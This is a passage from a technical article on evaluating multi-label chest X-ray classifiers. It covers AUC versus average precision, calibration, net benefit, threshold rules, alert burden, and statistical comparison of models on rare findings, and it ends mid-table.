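- McDermott and colleagues advise using AUC to compare models with no particular use in mind, and also where missed cases are costly or where several patient groups must benefit equally. They reserve AP for tasks where false positives are the main expense and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as choosing molecules for costly experiments.
- Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUC, which covers only the part of the ROC curve with few false alarms (for example, up to 10% of negatives). They want prevalence stated next to any AP.
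- Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, recommend AUC together with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness and a plot of the scores for patients with and without the disease. They advise against AP because it ignores true negatives, and against partial AUC because its cut-off has no basis in the costs of a decision.
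- The CXR-LT organisers rank by AP but also publish AUC, F1 and calibration error.

The choice between AUC and AP matters only for some pairs of models. According to *Resolving power* (2023), the two measures rank a pair the same way if one model's curve lies above the other's throughout. If the curves cross, AP favours the model that does better among the highest-scoring images. The same paper warns that precision-recall curves are imprecise when positives are few, which is when researchers most often recommend them.

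Comparing AP across hospitals is especially risky. A 2026 CXR-LT task tested models on six findings they had not trained on. Every model had a higher mean AP on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) than on images from PadChest, which supplied the training data. Dong and colleagues caution against concluding that the models generalise well, because the NIH set had only 79 images and scoliosis (a curved spine) appeared in 35% of them, compared with 80% of the PadChest test images.

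AUC is still valid when a finding is rare, and it is safer than average precision (AP) for comparing results on sets with different prevalence. AP is useful for comparing models on the same images when the top of the ranking matters most. A hospital still needs the sensitivity, specificity and precision at the threshold it will use.

### Calibration and net benefit

A model is calibrated for a finding if its scores match the observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the images that score 0.2 for effusion should show an effusion. A model can rank images well and still be badly calibrated. Dong and colleagues found that several challenge entries had high AUCs but large expected calibration errors (ECE). ECE is the weighted average gap between the mean score and the actual share of positives in groups of images with similar scores.

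A model can have a low ECE for a rare finding without being able to detect it. If 1% of images show a fracture and a model gives every image a fracture score of 0.01, its ECE is zero, but its AUC is 0.5. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a plot of observed frequency against score, because a single number cannot show whether the model overestimates or underestimates. A model with 14 findings needs 14 such plots. If a finding's scores are consistently too high or too low, a developer can often correct them with a simple formula that adjusts each score but keeps the images in the same order, so the AUC and AP do not change.

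Calibration still doesn't show whether alerts do more good than harm. Net benefit addresses this by subtracting a penalty for false alarms from the true alerts:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Here N is the number of images, TP the number of true alerts and FP the number of false ones. The value t is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would want to act. At a t of 10%, the doctor accepts up to nine false alarms for each case found, and at 5%, up to 19. A program that never alerts has a net benefit of zero.

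For the pneumothorax program with 9 true and 99 false alerts per 1,000 images, a t of 5% gives

0.009 − 0.099/19 = 0.004

This beats both never alerting and flagging every image, which would give −0.042. With a t of 10%, the result is

0.009 − 0.099/9 = −0.002

The alerts would then be worse than having no alerts, but the scores may still be useful, because a higher threshold would remove many of the false alarms.

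The threshold t should differ between findings. Doctors may accept many false alarms for a large pneumothorax, which can kill within hours, but few for an old rib fracture that needs no treatment. They may also disagree about the right threshold for the same condition. For one ovarian tumour model described by Van Calster and colleagues, clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%.

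### Rules for choosing a threshold

Developers often avoid these judgments by applying a standard rule. The simplest is a threshold of 0.5 for every finding, which the CXR-LT organisers use to calculate F1, a combination of precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

*Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) reports a mean AP of 0.585 and a mean F1 of 0.352 for the winning team. The third-placed team had a lower AP, 0.460, but a higher F1, 0.450. The fifth-placed team had an AUC of 0.859 but an F1 of only 0.094, probably because few of its scores for true cases reached the 0.5 threshold. A low F1 at a fixed threshold may therefore reflect the scale of a model's scores rather than its ability to detect disease.

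Most other rules choose a separate threshold for each finding. The next table applies several of them to the pneumothorax example, using rounded counts from the same bell curves. Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

| Cases found (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | Precision | F1 | Youden's index | Rule that selects this threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.49 | Maximum F1 |
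| 6 | 10 | 38% | 0.46 | 0.59 | None of these |
| 8 | 42 | 16% | 0.27 | 0.76 | Highest sensitivity with precision of at least 10% |
| 9 | 99 | 8% | 0.15 | 0.80 | Maximum Youden's index; highest sensitivity with precision of at least 5% |
| 10 | 248 | 4% | 0.07 | 0.75 | Sensitivity of at least 95% |

One set of scores can thus miss half of the cases or none of them, depending on the rule.

Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 gives precision and sensitivity equal weight. For a rare finding, this usually means a high threshold and many missed cases, which makes it a poor choice for an emergency. Van Calster and colleagues assess 32 performance measures and find that only F1 fails both of their criteria: correct probabilities should get the best expected score, and the measure should either be purely statistical or properly account for the consequences of errors.

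Youden's index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. In the example, finding one more case adds 1/10 to the index and one more false alarm subtracts 1/990, so one case counts as much as 99 false alarms. At a prevalence of 5%, it would count as much as 19. This ratio depends only on how common the finding is, not on how dangerous it is.

Requiring a fixed sensitivity, such as finding 95% of cases, is easy to explain but sets no limit on false alarms. The number of false alarms per case found varies with prevalence and with how well the model separates images with the finding from those without it. When cases are few, the threshold may depend on a single image. With ten cases, 95% sensitivity means finding all ten, so the lowest-scoring one determines the threshold.

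A precision floor limits the workload directly, but it applies to precision across all alerts. Lowering the threshold from the third row of the table to the fourth finds one more case and adds 57 false alarms. Less than 2% of the added alerts are correct, yet overall precision is still 8%, above the 5% floor. A developer should therefore report the precision of the alerts added each time the threshold is lowered, as well as overall precision.

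Van Calster and colleagues recommend starting from the decision instead. Clinicians choose the threshold t for the finding, and the program flags every image whose calibrated probability is at least t. This avoids the problem with the precision floor because it tests each image separately. However, it requires good calibration at the hospital using the program, which is hard to check with only a handful of cases. For very rare findings, a precision floor plus a cap on the number of alerts may be the most practical option.

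A threshold chosen on one dataset may not suit another, whatever rule was used to choose it. When Dong and colleagues rescored the challenge entries on smaller sets of images, AP and AUC followed more consistent trends than F1 did.

### How much the threshold matters for rare findings

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, tested whether better training or better thresholds would reduce missed cases of rare findings. They ran the same experiment on two datasets:

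- VinDr-CXR, with 15 labels and a test set of 1,500 images. Five labels count as tail findings, with 56 positives among them.
- MIMIC-CXR with the CXR-LT labels, 40 in all, and a test set of 78,946 images. Thirteen labels count as tail findings, with 2,889 positives among them and 48 to 454 for each.

All six steps used the same type of neural network and differed in the training method or the threshold rule. In the first five, each finding had the threshold that maximised F1 on a separate validation set. The sixth step reused the scores from the fifth and changed only the thresholds for tail findings. Each new threshold maximised sensitivity in the patient group with the lowest sensitivity, while keeping precision at or above 5%. The miss rate is the share of positive cases that score below the threshold, averaged over the tail findings.

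| Step | Method | VinDr-CXR: tail AP | VinDr-CXR: tail miss rate | MIMIC-CXR: tail miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training | 0.484 | 66.5% | 85.9% |
| 2 | Less weight on easy negatives | 0.521 | 55.1% | 86.4% |
| 3 | Step 2 plus more weight on rare findings | 0.485 | 61.4% | 85.1% |
| 4 | Training aimed at the worst-performing patient group | 0.564 | 54.0% | 88.8% |
| 5 | Step 2 plus more weight on rare combinations of finding and patient group | 0.558 | 47.1% | 86.6% |
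| 6 | Scores from step 5 with new thresholds | 0.558 | 26.9% | 74.1% |

New training and new thresholds together reduced the miss rate on VinDr-CXR from 66.5% to 26.9%. The new thresholds alone reduced it from 47.1% to 26.9%, an improvement with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 35 percentage points. On MIMIC-CXR, the new thresholds reduced the miss rate from 86.6% to 74.1%, while none of the training methods made much difference. Steps 5 and 6 have identical scores, so AUC, AP and calibration could not have detected any of the improvement from the new thresholds.

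The threshold rule also worked with the other training methods. On MIMIC-CXR, it reduced the miss rate from 85.9% to 77.3% with ordinary training and from 86.4% to 73.1% with the step 2 method. The 73.1% rate is slightly better than the step 6 result, so the extra weighting in step 5 brought no overall benefit on MIMIC-CXR.

Calibration was a poor guide to missed cases. On VinDr-CXR, ordinary training had by far the lowest ECE, 0.012, but the highest miss rate. The step 2 method had an ECE of 0.103 and missed fewer cases.

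The cost of the new thresholds was a large increase in alerts. The next table shows it for the scores from step 5.

| Dataset | Threshold rule for tail findings | Tail miss rate | Tail alerts per 100 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | Maximum F1 | 47.1% | 4.9 |
| VinDr-CXR | Precision floor of 10% | 31.3% | 18.2 |
| VinDr-CXR | Precision floor of 5% | 26.9% | 38.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Maximum F1 | 86.6% | 6.4 |
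| MIMIC-CXR | Precision floor of 10% | 81.1% | 7.1 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Precision floor of 5% | 74.1% | 19.3 |

On the 1,500 VinDr-CXR images, 38.9 alerts per 100 comes to about 584 alerts. At most 56 of them could be correct, so at least nine in ten were false. Moving from the 10% floor to the 5% floor more than doubled the alerts and reduced the miss rate by only 4.4 points. On MIMIC-CXR, by contrast, moving from maximum F1 to the 10% floor reduced the miss rate by 5.5 points and added less than one alert per 100 studies.

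The VinDr-CXR result is based on very few cases, and the improvement was uneven across findings. From step 1 to step 6, missed calcifications fell from 17 of 19 to 3, missed cases of interstitial lung disease from 6 of 16 to none, and missed consolidations from 9 of 11 to 1. Pham and colleagues report that pneumothorax changed little and that three cases of atelectasis are too few to draw any conclusion. Their averages imply that the final model still missed 3 of the 7 pneumothoraces, compared with 4 at the start, and 2 of the 3 cases of atelectasis, the same as before. The tail miss rate of 26.9% therefore hides a rate of about 43% for pneumothorax, the most urgent of the five findings. Because the average counts each finding equally, one case of atelectasis affects it about six times as much as one calcification.

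Pham and colleagues present their method as a way to audit models, not as a recommended setting for hospitals. The experiment supports that narrower use by showing that the choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of training method. However, it covers only one type of network, and the right balance between missed findings and alerts depends on who has to review the alerts.

### Many findings on one image

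Each threshold may look reasonable by itself and still contribute to an unreasonable total. Suppose a program checks for 14 findings with a specificity of 95% each, and that false alarms for different findings are independent. The chance that a normal image triggers no alert is 0.95 multiplied by itself 14 times, or 0.49. The program therefore flags 51% of normal images for at least one finding. More findings or lower specificity make this worse:

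| Specificity for each finding | Normal images flagged: 14 findings | Normal images flagged: 40 findings |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51% | 87% |
| 99% | 13% | 33% |
| 99.5% | 7% | 18% |

In practice, false alarms are not independent. A skin fold or a badly positioned patient might set off several alerts on one image, so the program would flag fewer normal images than if the alarms were independent. With 14 findings at 95% specificity, the share of normal images flagged could be anywhere from 5%, if all the false alarms fall on the same images, to 70%, if no image has more than one. The average is 0.7 false alerts per normal image in either case. The share cannot be calculated from the specificities for single findings alone, so the developer should measure how many normal images have any alert.

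A hospital can also limit the total share of normal images flagged and divide that limit among the findings. Under the same assumption of independence, flagging no more than 10% of normal images requires a specificity of about 99.25% for each of the 14 findings. If the hospital accepts 95% for pneumothorax to avoid missing cases, the other 13 need about 99.6%. Lowering the threshold for one finding therefore means raising the thresholds for others, which causes more of those cases to be missed.

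Some developers instead add a step that first decides whether the image is normal. Dong and colleagues describe one challenge entry in which a separate network does this, and any image it classifies as normal skips the second network, which looks for specific findings. This can eliminate many false alarms. But if the first network classifies an image with a small pneumothorax as normal, no threshold in the second network can recover it. Sensitivity for each finding should therefore be measured on the complete system, including the images that the first step removes.

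## Comparing two models when positive cases are few

Of the 3,000 images in the VinDr-CXR test set, only 11 show a rib fracture and two a collarbone fracture. A comparison of two models on collarbone fractures would therefore depend on two images. Researchers often ignore chance even when they compare overall results. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference on medical image analysis. More than 80% claimed that a new method beat earlier ones, but only 13% of the classification papers tested whether chance could explain the difference. Those papers had a median test set of 500 images and a median gain in accuracy of 0.01. Confirming a gain that small would take at least eight times as many images, and only a fraction of the images in a test set are positive for any one finding.

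### How the number of positives limits an AUC

A different sample of patients would give a slightly different AUC. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of this variation, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for an AUC of A measured on m positive and n negative images:

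SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (m × n)

Q1 is the probability that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and Q2 is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Their exact values depend on how the scores are distributed, but the following approximations are usually close enough:

Q1 = A / (2 − A) and Q2 = 2A² / (1 + A)

For an AUC of 0.85, Q1 is 0.7391, Q2 is 0.7811 and A² is 0.7225. With 10 positives and 1,000 negatives,

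SE² = [0.1275 + 9 × 0.0166 + 999 × 0.0586] / 10,000 = 0.0059

so the standard error is 0.077. More positives reduce it:

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.077 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.83 to 0.87 |

With 10 positives, we can't tell whether the model is mediocre or nearly perfect. Adding negatives hardly helps, because the standard error would still be 0.077 with 100,000 of them. When negatives far outnumber positives, the standard error at this AUC is about 0.24 divided by the square root of the number of positives, so halving it takes four times as many positives.

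### Perfect sensitivity on a handful of cases

Sensitivity depends on the positives alone. If a model's true miss rate is r, it has a probability of (1 − r)^m of catching all m cases in a test. That probability falls to 5% when r is about 3/m, which statisticians call the rule of three. A model that misses none of 30 pneumothoraces could therefore still have a true miss rate of about 10%. The rule overstates the limit when there are very few cases, but the exact value is easy to calculate as 1 − 0.05^(1/m). For a model with a perfect score on the VinDr-CXR test set, the limits would be:

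| Finding | Positives | Highest plausible miss rate after no misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 18 | 15% |
| Rib fracture | 11 | 24% |
| Collarbone fracture | 2 | 78% |

In *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, López Alcolea, Fernández Alfonso and colleagues (2024) tested a commercial program on X-rays of 784 emergency patients in Madrid and reported 100% sensitivity for both pneumothorax and fracture. The 95% confidence intervals were 15.8% to 100% for pneumothorax and 59% to 100% for fracture, which correspond to two and seven cases. Three patients had a pneumothorax and ten had a fracture, but the analysis left out images that the program had marked as "doubtful". Counting the excluded cases as misses would lower the sensitivities to 67% and 70%.

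The same study reports a pneumothorax AUC of 1, with an interval of 1 to 1. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that such zero-width intervals are misleading because they hide the uncertainty about cases outside the sample.

### A paired comparison, step by step

The first step is to run both models on the same images with the same labels. An image that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, so much of the chance variation cancels when one AUC is subtracted from the other. If r is now the correlation between the errors in the two AUCs, and both have the same standard error,

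SE of the difference = SE × √(2(1 − r))

With 100 positives and an AUC of 0.85 for each model, the standard error of the difference between the two AUCs is 0.035 if the models are tested on different patients, so that their AUC estimates are uncorrelated (r = 0). If they are tested on the same images, it is 0.025 when r is 0.5 and 0.011 when r is 0.9.

The next step is to group the images by patient. Four X-rays of the same pneumothorax on successive days provide much less information than X-rays of four patients. The CheXpert test set has 668 images from 500 patients (Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2021, *Structured dataset documentation*), so treating the images as independent does limited harm there. The problem is much more serious in the MIMIC-CXR test set, which has 5,159 images from only 293 patients, or about 18 per patient.

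The evaluator then calculates the difference in AUC for each finding, with an interval. There are two common methods.

The DeLong test works from the individual images. For each positive image, it takes the share of negatives that the image outscores under each model, and subtracts one share from the other. A pneumothorax that outscores 90% of negatives under the old model and 70% under the new one contributes −0.20. Each negative image gets a similar value, based on the share of positives that outscore it. If s₁² is the variance of these values among the m positives and s₂² the variance among the n negatives, then

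SE² = s₁²/m + s₂²/n

The ordinary version assumes independent images, so it suits test sets with one image per patient.

A paired bootstrap can handle several images per patient. For the CheXpert test set, a program would draw 500 patients at random from the 500 available, with replacement, so some would appear more than once and others not at all. It would include every image from each drawn patient, calculate both models' AUCs on that draw and record the difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded differences forms the interval. Drawing separate samples for the two models would lose the benefit of pairing.

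The bootstrap can't make up for too few positive cases. If only three patients have the finding, about 5% of draws contain none of them, and the AUC is then undefined. The other draws repeat the same three patients in different proportions. André and colleagues tested several interval methods on 24 medical imaging tasks and found that a reliable interval needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the measure and the method. Macro averages needed more cases than micro averages.

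The last step is to allow for the number of findings. If two models are equally good at all 14 findings and the evaluator tests each difference at the usual 5% level, there is a 51% chance that at least one will look significant, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 14, so each difference must be significant at the 0.36% level. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/14, the next with 0.05/13 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails.

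These corrections make false alarms less likely, but they make real losses harder to detect. Under Bonferroni, a loss must exceed 2.9 standard errors, instead of 2.0, to count as significant. With 10 positives and an r of 0.5, that means the measured AUC would have to fall by 0.22. That threshold may be reasonable for a researcher who wants to avoid announcing a spurious difference, but it's a poor safety check for a hospital.

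### Why "no significant loss" is weak evidence

Suppose the AUC for pneumothorax falls from 0.85 with the old model to 0.82 with the new one, on a test set with 10 positives. With an r of 0.5, the interval for the difference runs from −0.18 to +0.12. The loss is not significant, but the data are also compatible with a true loss of 0.18. A developer who wanted to report "no significant loss" could make this result more likely by testing on fewer patients.

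Hanley and McNeil calculated in 1982 that a study testing two models on separate patients needs 176 positive and 176 negative cases per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.900.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new model. Before the test, the developer and clinicians agree on the largest acceptable loss for each finding, called the non-inferiority margin. The new model passes on a finding only if the whole interval for the difference lies above minus the margin. The following invented results use an AUC of 0.85 and an r of 0.5:

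| Finding | Positives | Difference (95% interval) | Margin | Significant loss? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 1,000 | −0.018 (−0.035 to −0.001) | 0.04 | Yes | Passes |
| Nodule | 100 | +0.010 (−0.038 to +0.058) | 0.05 | No | Passes |
| Consolidation | 100 | −0.100 (−0.148 to −0.052) | 0.05 | Yes | Loss exceeds the margin |
| Pneumothorax | 10 | −0.030 (−0.18 to +0.12) | 0.03 | No | Too few cases to tell |

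A significance test would flag the loss on effusion, which is small but well measured, but not pneumothorax, where the difference between the models is very uncertain.

Choosing the margin is a clinical decision, and a small fall in AUC can mean a much larger fall in sensitivity. If the scores for positive and negative cases follow bell curves of equal width, a fall in AUC from 0.95 to 0.92 reduces sensitivity at 90% specificity from 85% to 76%. A margin of 0.03 would then allow nine more missed cases in every 100 positives. Clinicians may find it easier to set a margin for sensitivity at the threshold the hospital will use, although sensitivity usually takes more positives to measure precisely. The margin has to be set before anyone sees the results, because anyone who has seen them can choose a margin that the model passes.

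Margins are also useful when a developer claims only that a new design is as good as an old one. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) cut each X-ray into 64 squares, classify each square separately and average the results, so a doctor can see which squares influenced the score. They say the design classifies as well as a conventional network, with an AUC of 0.907 against 0.908. But it could plausibly affect findings differently, because an enlarged heart spans many squares and a nodule may fit inside one. Testing each finding against a margin would check for such differences directly.

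### How many images a rare finding needs

Suppose that 0.5% of a hospital's X-rays show a pneumothorax, both models have a true AUC of 0.85, and the margin is 0.05. The hospital wants an 80% chance that the new model will pass if it really is as good as the old one. The number of positives required is approximately

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2(1 − r) × (Q2 − A²) / margin²

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of passing. With an r of 0.5,

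m = 7.84 × 1 × 0.0586 / 0.0025 = 184

At 0.5% prevalence, finding 184 positives takes about 36,800 consecutive X-rays. Smaller margins are much more expensive, while models with similar errors need fewer cases:

| Margin | Positives (images) if r = 0.5 | Positives (images) if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 184 (36,800) | 37 (7,400) |
| 0.03 | 510 (102,000) | 102 (20,400) |
| 0.02 | 1,150 (230,000) | 230 (46,000) |

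Measuring one model's AUC takes fewer positive cases than comparing two models that make fairly different errors. About 90 positives are enough to estimate an AUC of 0.85 to within 0.05 either way, according to the formula in the online calculator *Calculate the sample size necessary to estimate an AUROC*.

Requiring the model to pass on every finding further increases the number of positive cases needed. Suppose a new model is just as good as the old one on all 14 findings and has an 80% chance of passing on each. If the results are independent, its chance of passing on all 14 is only 4%. Raising that to 80% requires about a 98.4% chance on each finding, which takes about 396 positives per finding instead of 184. No Bonferroni correction is needed, because a model that is unacceptable on one finding can't pass by doing well on another.

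### The case for the average

These numbers are a good reason to report the mean. Chance errors on different findings partly cancel, so the mean is much more stable than the result for any single finding. If the difference for each of 14 findings has a standard error of 0.04 and the errors are independent, the standard error of the mean difference is only 0.011.

Published intervals don't always reflect this advantage. Soin, Bhatu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*, ran a CheXpert-trained model on the CheXpert test set and calculated bootstrap intervals for five labels. They report an average AUC of 0.89, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.92. Those limits equal the averages of the five lower limits and the five upper limits, which would be correct only if the five errors were perfectly correlated. If the errors were independent,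 the interval would be about 0.87 to 0.91.

The second argument is that reporting the worst of 14 noisy differences exaggerates the loss. If two models are equally good at every finding and each difference has a standard error of 0.03, the worst of the 14 will show an apparent loss of 0.05 on average, so a critic could find an alarming loss in almost any new model this way. The findings with the fewest positives have the largest standard errors, so they will tend to show both the largest losses and the largest gains.

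Both arguments are correct, but they do not make the mean a safety measure, because a stable estimate of the average change is not an estimate of the change for pneumothorax. Some losses are also too large for selection to explain. The gap of 0.09 between AlexNet and GoogLeNet on nodules, described in the first section, is more than four standard errors even without allowing for pairing, while the worst of eight purely random differences would average about 1.4 standard errors.

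### Keeping the mean and the findings

Partial pooling is a compromise between trusting each finding's own result and trusting only the mean. It moves each measured difference towards the mean difference, and it moves the noisiest ones furthest:

pooled estimate = w × measured difference + (1 − w) × mean difference

w = T² / (T² + SE²)

T is the spread of the true differences between findings, which the analyst estimates from the data. Suppose that the mean difference is +0.01 and T is 0.02:

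| Finding | Measured difference | Standard error | w | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | −0.030 | 0.009 | 0.84 | −0.024 |
| Pneumothorax | −0.100 | 0.077 | 0.06 | +0.003 |

The effusion loss barely changes because it is based on many cases, while the apparent pneumothorax loss disappears. This method is useful for deciding which losses to investigate first, but it is dangerous to clear a model with it, because the mean of all the findings gets 94% of the weight in the pneumothorax estimate. If the new model fails on thin lines at the edge of the lung, its good results on effusion and cardiomegaly will hide the failure. T is also uncertain, because it is estimated from only 14 findings.

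Grouping similar findings reduces this risk. A developer might group nodules, fractures and small pneumothoraces because all three depend on fine detail, and average AUCs only within that group. Four findings with 25 positives each give a group mean about as precise as the AUC of one finding with 100 positives, if their errors are independent. The developer has to define the groups before seeing the results, since otherwise they could put a finding with a poor result into a group that hides it. Even in a well-chosen group, the mean can hide a loss on one finding.

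Only more positive cases can settle which model is better on a single finding, and an enriched test set is built to include them. Johnson and colleagues explain that the designers of the MIMIC-CXR test set chose reports so that every label was adequately represented. Enrichment does not distort the AUC as long as the added positives and negatives are typical of their kind. It also reduces the amount of expert labelling needed, because at an AUC of 0.85, 100 positives and 300 negatives give a standard error of 0.025, almost the same as with 1,000 negatives. However, the evaluator needs to recalculate precision using the hospital's own prevalence.

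Enrichment also helps with the selection problem. An evaluator can use the first test set to identify the finding with the largest apparent loss, then collect new positives for it and measure the loss again. The second estimate avoids the exaggeration caused by picking the worst result from the first test set.

### What 668 images can show about an ensemble

*Chest X-ray Bench* (Yosef, 2026) is an open benchmark of 43 classifiers, all trained on CheXpert with the same pipeline. Most predict the five leaderboard findings. An ensemble that combines the scores of six of the models reached a mean AUC of 0.9130 on the CheXpert test set, 0.0103 above its best single member (95% bootstrap interval 0.0022 to 0.0186). The interval excludes zero, so the ensemble is probably better on average.

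There is much less evidence for each individual finding. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) lists how many of the 500 test studies are positive for each label with at least 50 positives. The table combines these counts with the intervals that Soin and colleagues found for their own model on the same test set.

| Finding | Positive studies | AUC (95% interval) of Soin and colleagues' model |
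|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 153 | Not reported |
| Cardiomegaly | 151 | 0.88 (0.84 to 0.90) |
| Pleural effusion | 104 | 0.95 (0.93 to 0.97) |
| Edema | 78 | 0.89 (0.85 to 0.92) |
| Consolidation | Under 50 | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.88) |

The interval for the ensemble's mean gain implies a standard error of about 0.004. If the errors on the five findings are independent, the interval for a typical finding would extend about 0.018 either side of its measured gain, which is more than the mean gain of 0.0103. The interval for consolidation would probably be wider. If the errors are positively correlated, the intervals would be narrower. The mean gain could come from equal gains on all five findings, or from a loss of 0.03 on consolidation and gains of about 0.02 on the other four. The test set could not reliably distinguish between these two cases.

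Yosef's results for models trained only on consolidation show how unstable AUC can be for a single finding. On the validation set, which has 33 positive images, one model had an AUC of 0.906 and another had 0.888. On the test set, the second model led by the same margin of 0.018, scoring 0.872 to the first model's 0.854.

Bootstrapping the test images can't measure the uncertainty that comes from random variation in training. Yosef trained a ConvNeXt-Base network three times with different random seeds, which set the starting state and the order of the images. The mean AUCs on the test set were 0.864, 0.880 and 0.885, a spread twice as large as the ensemble's gain. A researcher who claims that one training method is better than another therefore needs several runs of each, but a hospital choosing between two finished products can ignore this variation because each product is a fixed model.

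The ensemble's score leaves out pneumothorax, lung lesion and fracture, and adding them would not help much. Each has fewer than 50 positive studies in the test set. In the validation set, Garbin and colleagues count eight positive images for pneumothorax, one for lung lesion and none for fracture. Yosef used the validation set to weight the ensemble's models separately for each finding, which would be impossible for fracture and close to guesswork for lung lesion.

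A useful test for pneumothorax might not need to be very large. The ensemble's narrow interval suggests that its errors have a correlation of roughly 0.9 with those of its best member, so 37 positives could be enough for a margin of 0.05 at an AUC of 0.85. But an ensemble resembles its own members, and for two unrelated products with a correlation of 0.5, the same test would need 184 positives.

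## Finding out why particular findings do worse

A model may do badly on one finding because the training labels are wrong, because it had too few examples, because shrinking the image erased the abnormality, or because learning other findings interfered. These causes need different remedies, and most remedies make the model somewhat worse on other findings.

Labels are worth checking first, since changing the network does not correct them. *CXR-LT 2024* compares two ways of extracting labels from 406 reports also labelled by hand. When rule-based software marked a report as positive for pneumothorax, it was right 56% of the time, against 87% for the language model GPT-4o. Averaged over 26 labels, GPT-4o's positives were also correct more often (79% against 71%), but they were correct less often for calcification of the aorta (86% against 100%) and pleural thickening (82% against 100%).

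Label errors also lower the AUC for some findings more than for others. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) deliberately corrupted the VinDr-CXR training labels, turning 40% of positives into negatives and 10% of negatives into positives. A network that started from DINOv3, which Meta trained on unlabelled photographs, lost 0.124 in mean AUC but 0.339 in AUC for atelectasis. A network that started from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, lost only 0.012 for atelectasis.

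### Are rare findings the hard ones?

The CXR-LT challenges are based on the idea that models neglect rare findings. The winning team in 2024 had a mean AP of 0.567 on findings present in more than 10% of training images, 0.263 on those in 1–10% and 0.136 on those in under 1%. These results are consistent with that idea, but AP depends on prevalence, so we can't tell from them whether rare findings are harder to detect.

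AUC doesn't have this problem. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) trained classifiers on two datasets and divided the findings into three groups by their number of positive training images. The ranges for ChestX-ray14 cover three types of network.

| Group | Mean AUC, ChestX-ray14 | Mean AUC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.731–0.759 | 0.837 |
| Middle | 0.773–0.811 | 0.798 |
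| Rare | 0.807–0.835 | 0.777 |

AUC rises with rarity on ChestX-ray14 and falls with it on CheXpert. The results for single findings suggest why. These are for one of the three networks, DenseNet-121, on ChestX-ray14:

| Finding | Positive training images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 12,375 | 0.682 |
| Effusion | 7,682 | 0.817 |
| Nodule | 4,214 | 0.734 |
| Pneumothorax | 2,397 | 0.850 |
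| Cardiomegaly | 1,542 | 0.872 |
| Emphysema | 1,279 | 0.904 |
| Pneumonia | 777 | 0.701 |
| Hernia | 128 | 0.915 |

Infiltration, the most common label, is a vague term. Hernia, the rarest, usually means part of the stomach has pushed up through the diaphragm, which can produce a large rounded shape behind the heart. Emphysema (damaged, over-inflated lungs) can change the outline of the whole chest. Nodules are small and easily hidden, so their AUC is 0.18 lower than hernia's despite 33 times as many training examples.

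Three labels account for most of the trend toward higher AUCs on rarer findings, so it doesn't show that rare findings are generally easy. Without infiltration in the common group, and without hernia and emphysema in the rare group, DenseNet-121's mean AUC is 0.770 for common findings and 0.785 for rare ones. Pneumonia is both rare and hard. Over all 14 findings, the rank correlation between rarity and AUC is 0.52, just short of significance at the 5% level.

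In CheXpert, rarer findings also tend to be harder to see. Effusions are common and often large, while lung lesions and fractures are rare and often subtle. That probably explains much of the opposite trend, although the two datasets also differ in their patients and labelling software. Qiu also used a loss that balances positives against negatives, so the results don't show how well models detect rare findings under ordinary training.

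A developer can separate the effects of rarity and subtlety by changing one and holding the other fixed. Training with a quarter, half and all of the positive images for a finding shows whether its AUC is still rising. If it is, more examples should help, but if it levelled off early, the cause is something other than rarity. Comparing the model's performance on small and large lesions within the same finding then tests subtlety directly.

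Variation between training runs is another clue, because a model with few examples of a finding depends more on chance. Over three runs, the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.011 to 0.030 for hernia, depending on the network, and 0.002 to 0.004 for effusion. A small number of hernias in the test set may add to the difference. Replacing DenseNet-121 with the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny raised the mean AUC from 0.798 to 0.803 but lowered the AUC for hernia from 0.915 to 0.875. With only three runs of each network, that loss could be due to chance.

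### Detail lost in small images

A nodule that is five or six pixels across in a 224-by-224 image would be about 13 pixels across at 512 by 512. The thin line at the edge of a pneumothorax is even more likely to be lost at the smaller size, while a heart is easy to recognise at either size.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured the effect on seven datasets totaling 816,183 images. They trained two types of network from up to three starting points: ImageNet, DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. The table shows the best AUC for each finding at each resolution, averaged over datasets.

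| Finding | 224 pixels | 512 pixels | Gain |
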